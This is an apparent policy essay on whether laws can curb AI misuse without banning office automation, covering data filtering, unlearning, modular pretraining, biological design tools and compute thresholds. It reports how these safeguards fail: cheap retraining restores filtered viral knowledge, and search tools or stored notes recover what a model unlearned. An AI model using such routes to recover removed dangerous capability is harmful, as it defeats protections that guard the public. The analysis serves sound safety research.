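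Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with other models on about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to construct attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a margin of error from three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported many more flaws than before, but they had also spent much more on looking. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. If so, restricting only the most generally capable models would do more to stop people constructing attacks than finding flaws.

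The same overlap exists in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Cryptographers test a system by trying to break it, so a model that can do their work can also attack the systems they design. A regulator who removed a model's ability to find attacks would probably also remove its ability to test a new system before people rely on it.

This evidence does not show that making a model better at bookkeeping makes it better at hacking. Programming, cryptography and hacking share subject matter as well as general reasoning, and an accounts department does not need a model that can attack a browser. But companies sell the same model to accounts departments and to customers who need those technical skills. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that making safeguards both strong and precise is a major challenge because cybersecurity has both helpful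 and destructive uses.

### Moving a misuse threshold

Suppose a regulator must set a misuse threshold for five AI models. Each has a score out of 100 for office work and another for dangerous biology. Employers can replace staff with any model that scores at least 50 for office work.

| Model | Work score | Misuse score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 30 |
| D | 75 | 60 |
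| E | 90 | 55 |

Model A has the same rank on both lists and the other four models' ranks each differ by one place, so the rank correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, about what Zhu found between real benchmarks. The law restricts every model whose misuse score reaches the threshold.

| Misuse threshold | Models restricted | Models still free to replace staff |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | D | C and E |
| 50 | D and E | C |
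| 32 | B, D and E | C |
| 25 | B, C, D and E | None |

With the threshold at 58, the law restricts one dangerous model but leaves the best model for office work on sale, although that model is almost as dangerous. At 50, the law restricts the two best models for office work, and employers can automate only what model C can do. Lowering the threshold to 32 adds only model B, which can't replace any workers. At 25, no model that can replace staff is left on sale, so a law against misuse has become a ban on office automation. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the law restricts between one and three job-replacing models, depending on where the regulator sets the threshold.

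The correlation describes existing models, and a company could build one that doesn't fit it. Suppose the maker of model E produces a version that still scores 90 for work but only 20 for misuse. The correlation across the five models would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Even the strictest threshold in the table would allow the new version to be sold, and employers could replace their staff with the model that scores highest for work.

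## Can a general model be trained without the dangerous part?

The version of model E that scores 90 for work and 20 for misuse is invented, but researchers have built small models on the same principle. They chose a subject, kept a model from learning it or tried to remove it afterwards, and tested what else the model had lost. These experiments are the best evidence that a developer can separate the abilities that enable misuse from a model's other abilities. The evidence is strongest where the danger comes from specialised knowledge, such as virology, and much weaker where it comes from skill at reasoning or programming.

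### What it means for a model to forget

Researchers who want a model to forget a subject divide their tests into a forget set and a retain set. The model should do as badly as possible on the forget set and as well as an ordinary model on the retain set. Both sets are necessary because a model that failed every question would meet the first goal but be useless. Performance on the retain set is hardest to preserve in subjects close to the one removed. Removing virology is unlikely to make a model worse at contract law, but it may make it worse at explaining how a cell works.

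A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before, during or after training. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before training starts. During training, a developer can confine knowledge of a subject to a few of the model's weights and delete those later. Unlearning adjusts a finished model to remove knowledge from it. Refusals and filters on use, by contrast, leave the knowledge in place.

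### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design but differed in which documents the researchers left out of the training data.

The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. The program passed any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total. The rest could go to the second stage, a small model (a classifier) trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text, because an article on hospital hygiene may mention pathogens repeatedly without helping anyone to make one. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent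 of the compute used for training.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific and instructional text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96 per cent there.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.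 Removing a twelfth of the documents caused no loss that the researchers could measure on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

Anthropic had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about those weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The filter thus removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

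$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Performance on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the subject that the experiment cannot show how well the filter would work on a model with a lot of it.

Chen and colleagues also found that their most accurate classifier, as measured on artificial examples of harmful and harmless text, made a poor filter. When they used it as a second check on real documents, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. A regulator therefore cannot approve a filter based only on how well it sorts examples, because someone has to train a model on the filtered text and test it.

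### Leaving out single words

Dangerous material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, and a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted French phrases. A filter that works on whole documents has to either discard the whole document or let the fragment through.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The filtering was meant to remove medical knowledge and preserve everything else, including biology. A classifier used the text on both sides of each token to decide whether it was medical, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. One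 version kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Let $C$ be the compute used to train a filtered model and $L$ its loss on medical text. Let $C_0(L)$ be the compute with which an ordinary model, trained on everything, reaches the same loss. Then

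$$\text{Slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

When the researchers removed whole documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. When they removed individual tokens instead, the fraction was less than 1/7,000.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not make the filtered model 7,000 times worse at medicine. If an ordinary model's loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$ (the exponent is invented), a slowdown of 7,000 would raise the loss by 56 per cent, and a slowdown of 30 would raise it by 19 per cent.

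On questions from Indian and American medical examinations, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Written answers to common health questions from models trained with token filtering were about a tenth as correct as the ordinary model's. One filtered model's answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in the humanities and in sciences outside biology and medicine did not noticeably fall.

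Models trained without the medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the ordinary model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. Some researchers had worried that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it. This result suggests otherwise, though the models may simply have learned to recognise unfamiliar words.

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added a few more errors. A developer can compensate for such errors by removing more text, but the most aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else.

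### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so if a vaccine laboratory needs the knowledge that was filtered out, the developer may have to train a second model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to get both versions from one training run by reserving a small share of the network for the knowledge to be removed.

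Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving some of its weights for biology so that they could remove that knowledge later. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. When the model read text clearly about something else, the reserved weights were turned off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text with an uncertain label could change any weight. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which removed the model's knowledge of biology. A developer could instead keep those weights for trusted users and delete them for everyone else.

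Labelling mistakes weaken this method less than they weaken filtering. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left even a few Spanish stories unlabelled, filtering soon stopped working, because the model learned Spanish from them. With the new method, once the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, training on the unlabelled stories mostly changed those weights too, so deleting them removed much of what the model had learned from those stories.

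On Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge. It also made training on general knowledge about 6 per cent less efficient. For a leading model, that would cost a lot of money, but far less than training a second model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, with a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, with little or no loss of general ability. The method remained comparable to filtering in models of up to 5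 billion parameters.

Switching off these modules may not fully remove what a model knows about a subject. Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. When they labelled only half of the training text, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. The model with its modules deleted therefore predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training, a slowdown of less than two. The two studies calculate the figure differently and use different subjects, so their results are only loosely comparable. Roland and colleagues also think small models make removal look weaker than it is, because much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is ordinary English. The gap between the versions with and without a subject did widen as the models grew.

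AE Studio, an AI research company, did this work with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes filtering as a "blunt instrument". Anthropic has not used the modules in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can apply unlearning to an existing model at a small fraction of the cost of training a new one, but it is the least reliable of these methods. Michaud and colleagues found evidence in small networks that a skill is hard to remove once it shares neurons with other skills, and there is similar evidence from larger models.

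Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, explains why an adjustment that damages a model's harmful answers tends to damage its harmless ones too. A question about exploiting a software flaw uses nearly the same words as one about repairing it, and the early layers of the network process the two in much the same way. Individual neurons also take part in many unrelated concepts.

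Ronchetti's remedy is to record the model's internal activity while it answers harmless questions on the subject, then allow only adjustments that preserve the main patterns of that activity. This cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, while its accuracy on matching harmless questions stayed at 100 per cent. On Gemma-3-4B the share fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. A quicker version of the method, tested on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity, removed about half of the Granite model's advantage over guessing but only an eighth of Gemma's. A model may therefore stop answering harmful requests while retaining most of the knowledge needed to answer them.

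Published tests may understate the damage unlearning does to a model. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that existing benchmarks do not check harmless questions close to the removed topic, where damage is most likely. Further training can also restore what a developer has removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found this even for filtered protein models. However, language models generally recover knowledge much sooner after unlearning than after filtering.

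### A model can read what it never learned

O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models an open-book test. For each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, they had a language model write a question that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts because they had never learned the facts, but did well with them because they could still understand what they read.

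An agent can find such passages itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, studied models that had unlearned harmless facts about public figures. One model's score on those facts fell from 57.7 to 44.6 after unlearning. With search tools, the same model scored 68.6, higher than before unlearning. A model that had never unlearned the facts scored 74.6 with the same tools, so unlearning made little difference once the model had tools. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) adds that an agent may keep the information in its stored notes and past conversations.

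Taking away the search tool would solve this problem, but an agent that cannot look anything up is of little use in an office. Chen and colleagues instead trained the model not to search for the forgotten facts, which lowered its score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. Its score on neighbouring facts, which it was supposed to remember, also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can find the dangerous information, a person can find it without a model, so the model probably adds little. This is a good argument about facts that are written down clearly in one place. It is less convincing when the useful information is spread over 40 technical papers that contradict one another, because then the model helps by understanding and combining them. Filtering does not remove that ability. Employers pay analysts and paralegals for the same ability, so a filtered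 model that is better at office work can also do more with any dangerous material it reads.

Filtering should therefore help most against dangers that depend on knowledge that is rarely written down or hard to find. Diagnosing a failed experiment may be an example, since a beginner often does not know what to search for. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and will not hold up as models improve. On this view, a robust solution would also keep a model from reasoning about the dangerous subject when someone supplies the facts. *Deep Ignorance* reports partial success at this. An extra round of training that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous biology kept filtered models from answering correctly even when given the abstract. The same training might also make a model unhelpful to a biologist who wants a paper summarised.

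The same weakness could help a company that keeps its weights secret. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could offer everyone a filtered model, but connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users.

### Small models and safe substitutes

None of these experiments produced a model that could replace an office worker. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained to follow instructions, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once an unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. The tests of retained ability covered school and university subjects, common sense and text prediction, but no office tasks like those in GDPval. A model without virology could probably still keep accounts, but nobody in these studies tested this.

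Medical knowledge was also a stand-in, used in place of dangerous knowledge. Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, so a classifier can recognise it fairly easily. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is a small part of virology and uses the same terms as the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. That suggests a developer may have to remove much more biology than is dangerous.

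How well filtering will work in much larger models is uncertain. Studies by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues both found that it became more effective as models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while one that Mistral released in October 2026 has a trillion.

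Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case. Roland and colleagues removed what their model had learned from cybersecurity research papers. But if Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvement, as Carlini and colleagues believe, a developer could delete every paper on hacking and still have a model that finds flaws, because it would have learned how by reading and correcting ordinary programs. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a desired one.

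Outsiders also know little about what companies filter. OpenAI has said that it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Some filters have other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model released in November, mentions filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters designed for individual harms to future work.

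### Who bears the cost

Filters do the most harm to people who use AI for biology and medicine. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly reduced their model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. At the setting they chose, the loss was not significant, but the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage on dangerous questions. Removing more of it would probably also remove more useful knowledge.

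The classifier's mistakes explain part of the damage. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a collection contained 1,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would remove 980 of them, miss 20, and also remove about 1,250 harmless ones. Most of the harmless documents removed would presumably be about biology or medicine, since those most resemble the hazardous ones.

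Even with a perfect classifier, filtering out hazardous documents would harm vaccine researchers, because they need some of them. For this reason, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that developers should put a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. The model then keeps the knowledge, and the developer has to rely on other safeguards to stop people from misusing it.

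Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. A university hospital could still use AI to study infections, and an insurer would be barely affected. The arrangement would disadvantage people who need the biology but cannot easily prove who they are or why they need it, such as a student, a doctor in a small clinic abroad or a patient with a rare disease. The public model would give them worse answers, and they might not notice, because it may produce a fluent wrong answer with no sign that it lacks the knowledge.

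## Are specialised biological design tools easier to single out?

A government could restrict the biological design tools that experts use to work on proteins and genomes, instead of removing virology from a general-purpose model. These tools aren't used for office work such as processing insurance claims, so restricting them would save hardly any jobs and wouldn't harm office workers. They may also increase the worst harm that an expert could do. Restricting them to prevent misuse is still harder than it looks, because dangerous tools are hard to tell from harmless ones and general-purpose models are starting to do the same work.

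### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids. Living things mostly use 20 kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model learns from these strings much as a chatbot learns from text. Developers hide some of the letters and train the model to predict them from the rest. To do this well, the model has to learn patterns in how proteins fold and work. Biohub, a research organisation, trained its model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences from across all of life. Genome models such as Evo 2 learn from strings of DNA instead.

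Other tools work with protein shapes. AlphaFold predicts the shape a sequence will fold into. RFdiffusion proposes new shapes, such as one that fits against a given target, and another program then finds a sequence that should fold into that shape. Drug researchers want binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, because they can block a protein that drives a disease. Biohub's researchers designed binders for five targets important in cancer and immunology, and the computer search took days rather than months.

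### A higher ceiling for experts

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models and biological design tools add to the danger in different ways. Language models gather existing knowledge, explain it to beginners and help when experiments fail, so more people can do what only specialists could do before. Design tools increase the worst harm that someone with expert skills could cause. Some biologists think that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and making their hosts very ill, and Sandbrink feared that design tools might help to overcome it. Sandbrink acknowledged that these risks were still largely speculative in 2023.

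The lead scientist of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a doctorate in virology but failed to turn a harmless vaccine strain of a bacterium into a dangerous one, even though he had the written procedures. Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped him. A tool for designing new proteins would have been little use to someone stuck at that stage.

Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that novices are unlikely to use biological design tools successfully, because the tools require both scientific knowledge and programming skill. If so, a government has far fewer people to watch for design tools than for chatbots. But those people are also the ones most able to turn a design into a real organism.

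### What a law could measure

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, identified biological design tools by their training compute and data. Its reporting requirements covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but for models trained "primarily on biological sequence data" the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. Developers of models above the lower threshold had to tell the government about their plans, how they managed risks and how they protected the model from theft, but the order did not ban any tool.

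Halstead found only three publicly known models above even the lower threshold. One of these, Galactica, is a language model that learned mostly from scientific text, so it is doubtful that the rule applied to it. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes, took at most $3.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train, roughly 1/270 of the threshold, and cost about $10,000.

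A regulator could lower the threshold to cover such programs, but compute is a poor guide to what they can do. PoET-2 has only 182 million parameters, and its developer claims in *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* that it outperforms models many times larger. A low threshold would also cover university laboratories and start-ups in many countries. Moulange and colleagues point out that these organisations lack the security budgets of big technology companies.

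The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty without setting a new threshold. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published in August, makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data and biological tools, and includes an appendix of legislative proposals. A bill in Congress from Senator Todd Young would make biological data easier to get by giving researchers a single point of entry to high-quality data, much of it from the federal government (Ripon Advance, *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026).

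The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. No biological tool had reached that figure when Halstead wrote, and many are probably too narrow to count as general-purpose. According to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, the Act also excludes models used exclusively for scientific research.

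A law could instead name what a tool must not be able to do. Pannu and colleagues recommend judging tools by whether they could help create something that might start a pandemic, rather than by a list of pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it misses new organisms and dangerous traits transferred between organisms. Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax", and a rule about pandemic-causing abilities would not affect most biologists.

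Such a rule is hard to enforce because the abilities are hard to test. A tester can ask a chatbot for information that experts already have and check the answer, but to find out whether a design tool can make a virus more dangerous, someone might have to build the virus. Halstead therefore suggests that governments review published research for evidence of dangerous abilities, without making the reviews public. Such reviews are much safer than building a virus, but they find only abilities that somebody has already written about, often after the tool has become free to download.

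### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers of biological tools already filter their training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. If such filters worked, a law could require them without defining which tools are dangerous.

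Maiwald and colleagues, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this in a study from October 2026. They trained protein models with the ESM-2 design from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some models learned from all the proteins in a standard collection. Others learned from the same collection with either all viral proteins removed or only those from viruses that infect humans removed. They then compared the models on viral and non-viral proteins.

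In one test, the researchers had models rank mutations by how much they change what a protein does, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. With all the training data, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. Without viral proteins in the data, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way. The filter thus removed most of the benefit of a larger model for viral proteins, with almost no effect on other proteins.

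Filtering affected some viral families more than others. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models performed best, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting missing amino acids, while some other families showed almost no decline in the mutation test. A filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 models are not very good with viruses even without filtering. The narrow filter was surprisingly efficient, since in the models with 650 million parameters, a broader filter that removed 42 times as many entries did only 1.6 times as much damage to performance on viral proteins.

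However, the loss was cheap to reverse. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of it, and for the largest model the computing cost less than $80. A rule of thumb shows how small this is beside the original training. If a model has $N$ parameters and reads $D$ tokens, which here are amino acids, training takes about

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (3\times10^{9}) \times (3.15\times10^{11}) \approx 5.7\times10^{21}$$

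operations. Reversing the filter took at most 0.4 per cent of that. At the same prices, training the whole model from scratch would cost about $19,000, and it would still fall far below the threshold in Biden's order.

Most leading biological tools are open-weight, so their developers cannot stop anyone from retraining them. Retraining takes some skill in machine learning and the right data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. A filter on a freely released tool would therefore mainly stop people who don't know how to retrain it. Under Sandbrink's distinction, these are the wrong people to stop, because the worry about design tools is what experts could do with them.

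Withholding data may work better than filtering it. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some virus families, the models got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that a model needs examples of a family to perform well on it. Governments cannot withdraw sequences that are already public, but they could control new measurements of what dangerous viruses do. Pannu and colleagues say that a shortage of data on function still limits biological models. Congress would have to decide whether such measurements belong in the collection that Young proposes.

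A regulator can't tell from this evidence how much danger a filter prevents. Maiwald and colleagues measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody has a benchmark that converts such skill into a risk of harm. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and a model with a different design might respond differently to filtering.

### General-purpose models begin to design proteins

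Sandbrink suggested in 2023 that language models might eventually become better at biological design than specialised tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, provides evidence that this has begun.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the proteins, and 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent, bound their targets. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report, compares this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, though the two figures come from different experiments. More than half of GPT-6.2's successes were against a single target, and only one was against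 the hardest. Newer specialised tools do better, with NVIDIA reporting a success rate of 63.5 per cent for Proteina-Complexa against one target.

A second experiment tested whether the models could write sequences for existing protein shapes. For six nanobodies, which are very small antibodies, the models rewrote the parts that bind to the target. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70 per cent) still bound, as did 179 of 272 (66 per cent) redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines. The higher rates are unsurprising, because the models started from proteins that already worked.

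In a computer test that involved designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, notes that the models are weak at predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, that they may have memorised parts of some benchmarks, and that binding is only an early step towards a useful drug.

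So no general-purpose model has gone from a target to a working new binder without specialised help. A government that removed every specialised tool today would still slow this work. But it would have to remove the programs that predict structures and choose between candidates, as well as those that propose designs. Biologists use structure predictors for many kinds of harmless work, so the restriction would cover far more than the few tools that look dangerous.

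A general-purpose model can also run the specialised tools itself. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had produced 1,320 binder designs for 15 targets, using specialised models as filters. The Claude models found binders for 14 of the 15, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. When designing for all the targets in one session, Mythos Preview succeeded with 26.7 per cent of its designs and Opus 4.8 with 22.6 per cent. Adaptyv, a laboratory that tested the designs, says the models had the same publicly available tools. Such agents lower the programming-skill barrier that Halstead described. The user still has to do the laboratory work, which most novices in Active Site's trial could not do.

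Taking a tool off the internet might not stop such a model from using it either. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools when testers had switched off OpenAI's outer filters. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI now also tests whether GPT-6.2 can invent new methods in computational biology.

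Some models belong to both categories from the start. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro from a small version of its general model GPT-4o, then trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* joins the protein model ESM3 to the language model Qwen3 so that it can explain in words what a protein probably does. The wording of Biden's order would fit such models badly. If a company trained a model on 10 trillion tokens of text and then on 315 billion tokens of protein data, the amount used for each of Maiwald and colleagues' models, biological sequences would make up only 3 per cent of the training data. The model would not have been trained "primarily" on them, so the threshold of $10^{26}$ would apply instead of $10^{23}$. A law could count the last stage of training separately, but a company could then avoid the lower threshold by mixing the protein data into the first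 stage.

### The cost to vaccine and drug research

Restricting design tools could do patients considerable harm. By 2023 several AI-designed molecules were already in early clinical trials, and Moulange and colleagues list vaccines and cancer treatment among the fields that benefit from these tools. The extent of the harm would depend on which restriction a government chose.

Reporting would be a small burden if it applied only to a few large models. Removing viral proteins from the training data would barely affect most drug research, since Maiwald and colleagues found that performance on other proteins hardly declined. It would hinder vaccine researchers, who want to know which mutations might let a virus escape immunity so that the next vaccine covers those mutations. These researchers, like anyone else, could add the viral data back.

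A ban on publishing weights would do more to stop misuse but would harm science much more. Researchers check one another's work by running the same program and adapt published tools to their own problems. If companies and universities kept the weights to themselves, a small laboratory would need permission to repeat an experiment, and its developers might move to a country without the rule. The ban would achieve less as general-purpose models got better at design.

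Controls on new data about dangerous viruses seem like the better option, because they affect fewer researchers and apply regardless of which kind of model someone uses. They would still need an exception for emergencies, because researchers designing a vaccine in the first weeks of an epidemic need the same data that the controls would keep from the public.

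## Can a law define the forbidden model?

Legislators who want to restrict general-purpose models must define them clearly enough that a company can tell, before paying to train a model, whether it will be legal. They have tried measuring the compute used in training, comparing models with people, and listing the catastrophes a model might cause. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk campaign group, has proposed using a combination of traits instead. Each definition would restrict a different set of models, and none was designed mainly to protect jobs.

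### Counting operations

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which covers AI systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up a programme that tests these systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

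A compute threshold is easy to check. Suppose a chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and a data centre has 100,000 of them. The time it needs to reach the American threshold is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5}\times 4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

An inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can estimate the training compute without using the model. The developer can do the same calculation before training starts, but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do until it exists.

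However, compute is at best a rough guide to a model's general ability, and it does not measure which abilities the model has. Suppose a company trains two models with $2\times10^{26}$ operations each and filters dangerous biology out of the training data for one of them. Both models exceed the threshold and can replace the same office workers, but only the unfiltered one can help with a pathogen. A law based on compute treats them identically, so it gives the company no reason to filter. President Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological data in an attempt to account for what a model had learned as well as how much.

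Hawley and Blumenthal's bill opens with a list of things that AI puts at risk, including "healthy labor and other markets." But this concern does not affect which systems meet the compute threshold.

The AI Act is more flexible, because a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Commission may consider test results, for example, or whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The number of business users is the criterion most closely connected with jobs, since a model with many business customers is probably doing paid work. But it doesn't distinguish firms that use the model to help their staff from firms that use it to replace them.

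A compute threshold works better for deciding which models to test than which to ban. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, testing it takes some of the developer's time and money, but banning it prevents the public from using it.

### As good as people, or better?

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence in the United States. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

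In an early summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. One is AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The other is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

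The introduced bill appears to be narrower, dropping "match" and replacing "a broad range" with "most". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

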